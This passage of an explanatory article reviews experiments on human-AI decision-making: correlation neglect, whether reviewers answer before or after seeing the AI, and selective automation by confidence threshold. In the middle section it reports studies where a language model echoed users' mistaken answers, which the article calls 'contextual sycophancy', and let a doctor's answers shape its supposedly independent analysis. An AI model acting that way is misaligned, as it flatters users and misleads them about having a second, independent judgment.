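A radiologist who treats the prediction as unrelated evidence raises the estimate to 78%. The AI's prediction is accurate for patients in general, but here it moves the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. With the measured values of b and d, the radiologist would reach about 64%, so underweighting the AI makes the error smaller.

The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect reasoner with the same information would have lowered them. A model that included the neglect fitted the data clearly better than models without it.

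Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the unaided readings by what the neglect should do to them:

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as unrelated | Share of readings | Observed change in average error when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the experts' yes-or-no verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by how common they are, so the average effect of the AI was close to zero.

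Blinding does not correct either mistake, because a radiologist who reconciles the two judgments afterwards still has to work out how much the AI adds. A formula fitted to blind readings from past cases can estimate this. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

The 78% figure may overstate the AI's lead over the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the opinions of the other participants instead of the five experts, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave probabilities without reasons. The researchers leave open whether the results apply to generative AI, or to radiologists with more training and experience with the tool.

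### When distrust helps

Amin and colleagues give a formula for what correlation neglect costs when the answers are numbers. Precision is one divided by the error variance. Let T be the sum of the human's and the AI's precisions, τA the AI's precision and λ the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Leaving out any knowledge from before the case, a person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

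1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the error the person would have if the errors did not overlap, and the second is the error that the overlap adds. For the blinded radiologist in the tumour example, T is 1.25, τA is 1 and λ is 0.1. The radiologist would expect an error of 0.80 but have one of 0.93. That is still lower than the error of the AI alone, but it assumes that the radiologist gives the AI 80% of the weight, which would be the right share for its accuracy if the errors were unrelated.

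*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no answers and adds a measure of trust. If a person ignores a large overlap between their evidence and the AI's, they count the shared evidence twice, and a weak AI can make them less accurate than they were alone. Distrust protects them because they give that evidence less weight. In this model, an AI that is more accurate than the person can't make them less accurate on average, though it can still mislead them in individual cases.

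When the AI is more accurate than the person, distrusting it mostly lowers accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, already has half of the AI's information and ignores the overlap. By the formula in Kong and colleagues, the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. If the person gives the AI half the weight they should, that limit drops to about 73%.

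Kong and colleagues then estimated trust from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Their analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people who answered first and then saw a language model's response. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both well behind today's best. People gave the AI's evidence about 29% of the proper weight, close to the radiologists' 26%. Unlike the radiologists, they did not completely ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, but that overlap was small. They already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's information and 13% of Llama's.

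With either model's help, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. But people working with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. That was still too low, though it is far above the 34% acceptance rate that Berger and colleagues estimated for people given AI advice, perhaps because GPT-4o was so much more accurate than the people it advised. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question. The rule selected GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time, still slightly less often than GPT-4o alone.

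With Llama, people scored 79.5%, about the same as the AI alone (78.7%) and 1.4 points higher than the simulated rule. The rule used only how confident the person was and how often Llama got the question right. People could also read Llama's response, and Kong and colleagues think people sometimes recognised bad reasoning in it.

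## Experiments on whether the human or the AI answers first

Most research on advice-taking, including the experiments by Kong and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, keeps the order of the human's and the AI's answers fixed. To find out which order leads to better decisions, researchers have to give similar people the same cases and the same AI, and change only when the AI's output appears. A few experiments have tried this, and their results conflict.

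### Gains where the AI is wrong, losses where it is right

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first usually agree with it more often. This makes them more accurate on cases the AI gets right and less accurate on cases it gets wrong. Hiding the AI's answer at first does the opposite, so its overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Let e be the AI's error rate. Let G be the number of percentage points that blinding adds to reviewers' final accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, and L the number it takes away on cases the AI gets right. Blinding changes overall accuracy by

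eG − (1 − e)L

which is positive only if

e > L / (L + G)

Suppose, using invented figures, that blinding raises radiologists' final accuracy from 40% to 60% on scans the classifier gets wrong and lowers it from 98% to 96% on scans the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, the radiologists get 10 more of those 50 right and 19 fewer of the other 950. That is a net loss of 9 correct readings, even though the gain in percentage points is ten times the loss. With these figures, blinding raises overall accuracy only if the classifier errs on more than about 9% of scans.

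People who override a good AI without much skill at choosing when to do so add more errors than they correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of trials, overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have added three errors for every one corrected. People followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 62% to 67% of trials, while following the AI every time would have been correct in 75%. The experiment varied how much detail came with the advice, not whether the human or the AI answered first. The detail changed how often people followed the AI but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

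Blinding could work in the same way, by making people follow the AI less often whether it is right or wrong. G and L are then both positive, and whether blinding helps depends on the AI's error rate. But if answering first makes people better at judging the advice, they can do better both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and blinding then helps at any error rate. The experimental results differ mainly on which of these happens.

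Researchers can compare the two orders by measuring reviewers' final accuracy, separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. They can't compare how often reviewers change their answers, because reviewers who see the AI's output first have no earlier answer to change, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. When these reviewers agree with the AI, they may have copied it or reached the same answer themselves.

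### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their answers

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. Eleven of them saw the AI's confidence scores from the start, with a red triangle beside every finding it scored at 60% or more. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to see the same information and could revise their answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had reported it.

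| | AI alone | AI-first | Independent-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 94% | 91% (1) | 90% (1) |
| Absent findings wrongly reported | 6% | 8% (1) | 9% (1) |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% (3) | 17% (3) |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 100% | 96% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 0% | 62% (2) | 66% (4) |

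The numbers in brackets are standard errors in percentage points. The one-point difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, and Fogliato and colleagues say their experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size. Overall accuracy is also a crude measure here because only about 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%, higher than either group of radiologists.

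The last two rows cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least. Blinding lost 2 points where the AI was right and gained 4 where it was wrong, so by the formula it helps only if the AI errs on more than a third of cases. Across all findings, the AI erred on 6% of cases. At that rate, blinding would lose about 1.6 points on these findings.

These estimates are rough. The loss is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, and the gain is 4 points with a standard error of 4.5, after combining the two groups' standard errors. If the true loss were 1 point and the true gain 8, blinding would help on balance once the AI's error rate passed 11%. If the loss were 3 points and the gain 1, the threshold would be 75%. The data don't rule out a loss of zero, in which case any gain would be enough for blinding to help.

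The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, 65 of them towards the AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, whereas the people in Kong and colleagues' analysis adopted GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements. Since fewer than 1% of answers changed, the radiologists' final accuracy must be within one percentage point of their accuracy without AI. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing AI-first review with review without AI.

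People often keep their first answers, and the study's design may have encouraged this, because radiologists had to return to a finished form with 33 entries to revise an answer. Fogliato and colleagues note that reopening a completed analysis takes effort, much like resuming an interrupted task.

Comparing findings just above and just below the cutoff for a red triangle shows how strongly the AI influenced each group. A finding the AI scores at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one it scores at 60%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists in the AI-first group reported 48% of the findings just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it, a difference of 28 points. In the independent-first group, the difference was 15 points, with 40% reported above the cutoff and 25% below. Some of that smaller difference probably reflects real differences between the findings, because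 those radiologists changed few answers.

Seeing the AI's output first influenced the radiologists less on findings that need immediate care, where mistakes are most dangerous. Of the urgent findings the AI flagged, the AI-first group reported 67% and the independent-first group 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined urgent findings more carefully whatever the AI showed. If so, blinding protects independence mostly on less urgent findings, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

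Radiologists who answered first and those who saw the AI's answer first both averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so widely that the study could have missed a real difference. When they disagreed with the AI, the radiologists who had answered first were less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion. A hospital that blinds its reviewers to find disagreements should therefore send those disagreements to a second person automatically, as in the tie-breaker rule that Berger and colleagues propose.

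### Doctors working with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders on 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. They used a customised version of GPT-4, which is far behind today's best models. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the system at the start. In the independent-first group, 43 doctors first wrote their answers using ordinary reference works and web searches, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system then gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on both.

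Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 85% and the independent-first group 82%. Before consulting the AI, the independent-first doctors had scored 75%. Adjusted for differences between cases and doctors, the AI-first group's lead was 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 3.

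The paper, like the 2025 preprint, gives the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% may be a rounded median, because the paper also reports a median of 89.5%. Both figures are higher than either group's score, but the difference was not statistically significant and the AI's score comes from only 30 responses. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The independent-first group closed about half of the gap between that score and the AI's, and the AI-first group closed at least two thirds of it.

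The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that determine what happens to a patient. The two groups were about equally good at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The higher score on diagnosis and next steps is the strongest result for AI-first review among professionals, but it was a secondary outcome and covers only 4 of the 19 points available. The test also treated every case as a separate observation, although each doctor completed several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

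Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these doctors revised their answers. After consulting the AI, the independent-first group improved its diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The doctors may have revised their answers because the system showed exactly where its analysis differed from theirs, whereas the radiologists saw only scores and triangles.

### When the human's answer reaches the AI

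The two groups of doctors did not get the same advice. In the independent-first group, the system received the case and the doctor's answers together, although its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the answers. A language model generates text from its whole input, so instructing it to ignore one part does not remove that part's influence.

Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group, to check whether the doctor's answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent ones. In 48% of the independent-first cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they compared doctors' answers with lists the AI had produced for the same cases without seeing any answers, and found complete overlap in 3%. For the recommended next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52% of the independent-first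 cases and 24% of the chance comparisons.

The trial therefore compared two kinds of advice as well as two orders. Some of the AI-first group's lead may come from better access to the AI's independent suggestions. That part of the lead would be evidence against showing the AI the doctor's answer, rather than against having the doctor answer first.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied what happens when the human's first answer is wrong. They asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed the task with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items from outside the experts' top six. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the AI's recommendations.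 The more of a person's errors the AI repeated, the worse its advice and the person's final ranking were.

Half of the participants then learned techniques to keep the AI from repeating their mistakes, such as leaving their own assumptions out of their messages and asking for criticism. The AI became less likely to put a wrong item at the same rank as the user had, but it repeated just as many wrong items overall.

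These are correlations, and a misleading scenario could cause the same mistakes in both the person and the model without either influencing the other. Everett and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point because it used the AI's answers to the same cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers. But they measured only how much the AI's lists overlapped with the doctors', not whether the overlap made the lists less accurate.

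Giving the AI the reviewer's answer undoes the benefit of blinding the reviewer, because the AI follows the human and their errors become correlated again. A doctor who has missed the right diagnosis is likely to see the AI repeat their own list, which then seems to have support from a second source. The veterinary experiment avoided this problem because its image classifier received only the X-ray. With a language model, the software should send only the case, save the response and hide it until the reviewer has answered. A separate step can then compare the two answers.

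### Experiments in which answering first helped

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports that answering first raised accuracy much more than AI-first review did in either of the experiments above. The analysis covers 130 people who tried to solve two well-known puzzles. One was the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The other was the Monty Hall problem, about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors.

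People without AI chose the right answer 33% of the time. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start were right 49% of the time. A third group could answer before consulting ChatGPT, and nearly everyone in it did. Their accuracy rose from 38% on the first attempt to 67% on the second. The 18-point difference between the two groups with ChatGPT has a 95% interval from 2 to 34 points. The researchers removed 17 people from the analysis for inconsistent responses, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they hadn't opened any of its answers, which could have affected the groups unequally.

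ChatGPT's answers were written in advance and always correct (e = 0), so anyone who copied them would have scored 100%. Blinding raised accuracy by 18 points on these cases, but the experiment could not test whether blinding helps people catch the AI's errors.

Most people in the AI-first group never saw the AI's answers, which appeared only if they double-clicked on one of three ready-made prompts. The 41 people in this group opened 26 responses in 82 attempts at the puzzles, so they consulted ChatGPT in at most 32% of attempts. The 39 people who could answer first opened 52 responses in 78 attempts, so they consulted it in at most 67%. If everyone who looked at a response had got the puzzle right and everyone else had done as well as people without help, the two groups would have scored up to 54% and 78%. The difference in how often people looked is therefore more than enough to explain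 the 18-point gap.

Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that attempting the puzzle first made people notice a conflict between their intuition and other possible answers, so they wanted to check. That may be right, and this desire to check would be valuable wherever consulting the AI is optional, but it would not help a hospital whose software displays the AI's finding automatically.

Better evidence for having reviewers answer first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a *Management Science* paper that describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, some saw it together with the clinical information, and some had no AI. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least. The doctors who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and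 engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

If blinding improves judgment in this way, it can make reviewers more accurate when the AI is wrong without making them less accurate when it is right. But the doctors seem to have benefited from considering the AI's reasons carefully, and thinking aloud may have made them do so more than they would in a busy clinic.

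Older experiments, mostly with members of the public and with AI that predates today's language models, gave mixed results. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people predicted better if they recorded a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the result as an improvement in team performance, while Fogliato and colleagues call the gains marginal. Some of the same researchers had found no difference between the two orders in an earlier, similar experiment.

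Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people who answered first relied less on wrong AI advice. They studied cognitive forcing designs, which interrupt people's automatic acceptance of an answer, for instance by making them wait or commit to a judgment. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

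People can rely less on wrong advice without becoming more accurate overall. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues showed people the AI's answer from the start and varied how long they had to decide. With more time, people agreed with the AI less automatically. When the researchers allocated time according to the AI's confidence, people did better on cases where the AI was wrong and unsure, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of allocating time.

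### Why the results differ

The table compares the three experiments that report accuracy or scores for both orders.

| Experiment | AI alone | Independent-first | AI-first | How people saw the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 94% | 90% | 91% | Scores and red triangles on the screen |
| Everett and colleagues | 87% or 90% | 82% | 85% | Written analysis after pasting in the case |
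| Hussein Keke and colleagues | 100% | 67% | 49% | Written answers, only if they clicked |

In all three experiments, people scored below the AI alone in both orders. They did better in the order in which they used the AI more. The veterinary radiologists used it more when it was on the screen from the start, and the puzzle-solvers used it more after trying the problem themselves. When an AI is this much better than the people it advises, almost anything that makes them use it more will raise their accuracy.

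Another experiment, also with an algorithm that outperformed people, supports the link between when people see an algorithm's advice and how much they use it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, asked people to watch contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* and predict whether they would cooperate or betray each other. The algorithm flagged some videos as likely to end in cooperation or betrayal. People relied significantly more on flags they saw before watching than on those they saw afterwards.

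Using the AI's advice more becomes harmful if the AI is bad enough. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tested this by varying both the algorithm's quality and the timing of its advice. Teams made better predictions when the advice came early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome. With a poor algorithm, this combination lowered their performance. The result fits the accounting, although teams that discuss a problem may respond to timing differently from a radiologist working alone.

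In *It Depends on the Timing*, a chatbot gave teams facts they needed to choose a new product, rather than a verdict on which one to choose. Teams that received the facts in the first half of their discussion made better decisions than those that received them in the second half. Similarly, a reviewer could see useful facts from the AI before answering, such as a patient's earlier test results, while the AI's conclusion stays hidden.

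The quality of the AI also mattered in a mammography experiment that varied who read the scans first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists gave second readings of scans from 220 women, after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The second reader always saw the first reader's marks, so the experiment did not test blinding. The AI alone was 74% accurate, while the radiologists who read first averaged 84.5%. After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8% if the AI had gone first and 85.0% if a radiologist had.

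The second readers added about 7 points to the AI's accuracy and only half a point to their colleagues'. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI, perhaps partly because some of the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise. They dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. They corrected 19% of first-reader errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and 14% when they didn't. Their corrections did not make up for the AI's lower accuracy.

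Whether answering first improves people's judgment of the advice may depend on how easily they can check it. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong can read the solution and check that the prices add up. A radiologist who sees a triangle beside a finding can only check it against the X-ray they have just read. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* could examine the AI's reasoning, which could be why they benefited from diagnosing first and the veterinary radiologists did not. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has varied both who answers first and how easily people can check the advice.

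Chance could explain some of the disagreement too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 62% to 66% on cases the AI gets wrong, researchers need about 2,250 readings of such cases in each group. If the AI errs on 6% of cases, they need more than 37,000 readings per group, and even more if each reviewer contributes many of them. Researchers can reduce the number by adding known AI errors and weighting the results by how common such errors are in practice. But reviewers who often see AI errors may stop trusting the AI, whether they answer before or after it. The British EDITH trial, which has 660,000 women and includes both orders, may be large enough without added errors.

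These experiments were also too short to show much about what happens with practice. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study used its AI system for an hour, and the veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's knowledge depends on how they have been working. In 23 of the model's 135 settings, people were better off handling the next case the way they had handled the previous 30, whether that was working independently or following the AI. If real reviewers behave like this, a short trial could favour whichever order its participants were already used to.

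## Sending only some cases to a human

In both independent-first and AI-first review, a human looks at every case, including those where the AI is almost certainly right and the human is more likely to introduce an error than correct one. With selective automation, the AI decides the cases it is confident about, and humans decide the rest.

### Choosing the threshold

A hospital could set this up in four steps:

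1. Calibrate the AI's confidence. The hospital groups past scans by the AI's score and replaces each score with the share of that group the AI got right.
2. Measure the radiologists' accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence.
3. Set a threshold at the level where the AI stops being more accurate than the radiologists.
4. Let the AI decide every scan above the threshold, and have a radiologist decide every scan below it.

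The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 scans right and the radiologist gets 880 right. The split by confidence is also invented.

| Classifier's confidence | Scans | Classifier's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 800 | 8 | 80 |
| 80% to 95% | 120 | 12 | 18 |
| Below 80% | 80 | 30 | 22 |

If the radiologist decides only the 80 least certain scans, the total falls from 50 errors to 42. If the radiologist also decides the middle group, the total rises to 48. The radiologist makes more than twice as many errors as the classifier overall, but improves the result by deciding only the scans on which the classifier does poorly.

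Selective automation changes accuracy by

s × (h − a)

where s is the share of cases that go to the human, and h and a are the human's and the AI's accuracy on those cases. Here that is 8% × (72.5% − 62.5%), or 0.8 percentage points. The radiologist's accuracy on the other 920 scans doesn't enter into it.

The tie-breaker rule did better in the earlier example, with 25 errors. But it needed 1,158 human readings instead of 80, and its result depended on the assumption that nobody's errors were correlated. With selective automation, people also don't have to combine the AI's answer with their own, which is why the researchers in the radiologist study favoured a similar division of cases.

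### Human accuracy at each level of AI confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested selective automation on fact-checking. Two of its three authors also worked on the radiologist study. People judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers used a database of 41,969 statements, 65% of them true, to calibrate the AI's probability that each statement was true.

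In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI, but they and the AI were right on different sets of statements. To show this, the researchers estimated a function V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI give it probability x of being true. The AI's own accuracy on such statements is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

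| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who see it, V(x) | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Where they did worse, they could have matched the AI by copying it, so they must have given it too little weight relative to their own view. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's slight distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, undervalued the AI but did not overrate themselves.

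Comparing the AI's accuracy with people's gives the best policy. The AI should decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the remaining statements, about 45% of the total.

### Showing people the AI's prediction adds almost nothing

The function V also predicts how well other arrangements will work, if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. In a second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table gives the whole system's accuracy and the average human time per statement, both calculated over all statements, including those the AI decided.

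| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Selective automation, people don't see the prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
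| Selective automation, people see the prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation with the prediction shown beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. But hiding the prediction lowered the result by only 0.2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who didn't see the prediction knew only that 57% of the statements reaching them were true.

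The prediction added so little because V is almost a straight line across the uncertain range. If half of the statements sent to people have an AI probability of 50% and the other half 65%, people who see these figures are right 62% and 67% of the time, or 64.5% on average. People who know only that the average is 57.5% are right about 64% of the time. The AI's prediction is most informative when it is close to 0% or 100%, and those statements never reach a human.

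When people had to decide every statement, withholding the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Under selective automation, it made almost no difference. A hospital that can automate the cases where the AI is confident can therefore keep its reviewers independent on the rest without losing much accuracy. If a human must decide every case, the hospital faces a trade-off between accuracy and independence.

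The experiment did not include independent-first review, in which people answer before seeing the AI's prediction and then either revise their answers or have a system combine them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination of the AI's predictions and people's answers would have been 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% from selective automation. Those answers came from people who had already seen the prediction, so they may have lost some independent information. But a separate estimate, which used answers given without the prediction, suggested that perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy only 2.2 points above what people achieved with the prediction in view, while selective automation had raised it 2.6 points.

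The researchers repeated the calculation with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, the best policy would still send them 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's prediction, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

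A smaller experiment shows how much accuracy people can lose by overriding a confident AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people difficult visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on 60%, along with the AI's probability for each possible answer. These people were right on 60.5% of the puzzles, while another group without AI was right on 24.6%.

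Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top choice was well ahead of its second. Accuracy would have been 69.5%. The share of the AI's right answers that were kept would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, while the share of its errors that people corrected would have fallen only from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation used 200 existing answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

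### A gain on factuality ratings

Human judgments can also add to those of an AI that does its own research. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI at Google DeepMind that searched the web and rated whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating as its answer, and used the share of usable runs that gave that rating as its confidence. Without the AI's help, 475 people rated the same 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

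The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of the people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%. Using the human majority instead of the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The formula accounts for this gain. The threshold sent 280 sentences to people, 14.6% of the total. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, and 14.6% of that 10.8-point difference is 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing which worked best on these sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, and the same threshold worked again in a later round with more practised raters.

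The method worked because people's accuracy dropped less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 least certain sentences than on all sentences, and the human majority's was 9 points lower.

### A broader test with almost no gain

That pattern does not hold for every kind of question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long reading passages, graduate-level science, factual searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. Three to five people, out of 420 in total, also answered each question.

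The researchers set aside one source on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time, and used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds. On the other 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the AI alone. This result doesn't establish that the combination helped, and the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

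The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect system for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. But judging from the accuracies, the AI was right and the majority wrong on roughly 28%, about three times as many. To gain from the human answers, the system had to find the 8.9% without including too many of the 28%, and the AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to do that. The thresholds gave the AI between 93% and 99% of the questions.

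The AI's confidence still had some use. When Xu and colleagues looked separately at the questions with the lowest confidence from each source, both the AI and people did much worse on them.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Low-confidence cases tested | 280 | 122 |
| AI, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
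| Human majority, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |

An AI's low confidence is therefore a good reason to send a case to a human only if the human is likely to do better. When a question is hard for everyone, the AI's confidence is low and the human gets the answer wrong. The participants in this study were members of the public, and specialists might well have been more accurate than the AI on the science questions where its confidence was low.

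### What to show the human on uncertain cases

Showing people the AI's suggestions can make them more accurate without making them more useful to the system. On the 122 low-confidence questions, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. When Xu and colleagues showed other participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, accuracy was 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

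About two thirds of that rise came from questions the AI had answered correctly. On those, people's accuracy rose 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant. People adopted an AI suggestion on 77% of the questions the AI got right and 61% of those it got wrong. If a system sends a case to a human because the AI may be wrong, a human who repeats the AI's correct answer does not make the system more accurate.

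Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. They gave different groups different parts of the AI's work and compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time, and this evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%. People who saw it improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no worse where it was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict together made people more accurate where the AI was right but less accurate where it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

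In a further round, the majority vote of people with this evidence was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined accuracy on all sentences to 91.3%. The researchers compare this with the earlier 89.3%, but the raters had more practice by then. In a later round, practised raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the evidence no longer made them more accurate. Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore come from practice rather than the evidence. Showing the practised raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

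These results support giving reviewers facts from the AI while hiding its conclusion, though the AI still influences their judgment by choosing which facts to show.

### Sending part of a case

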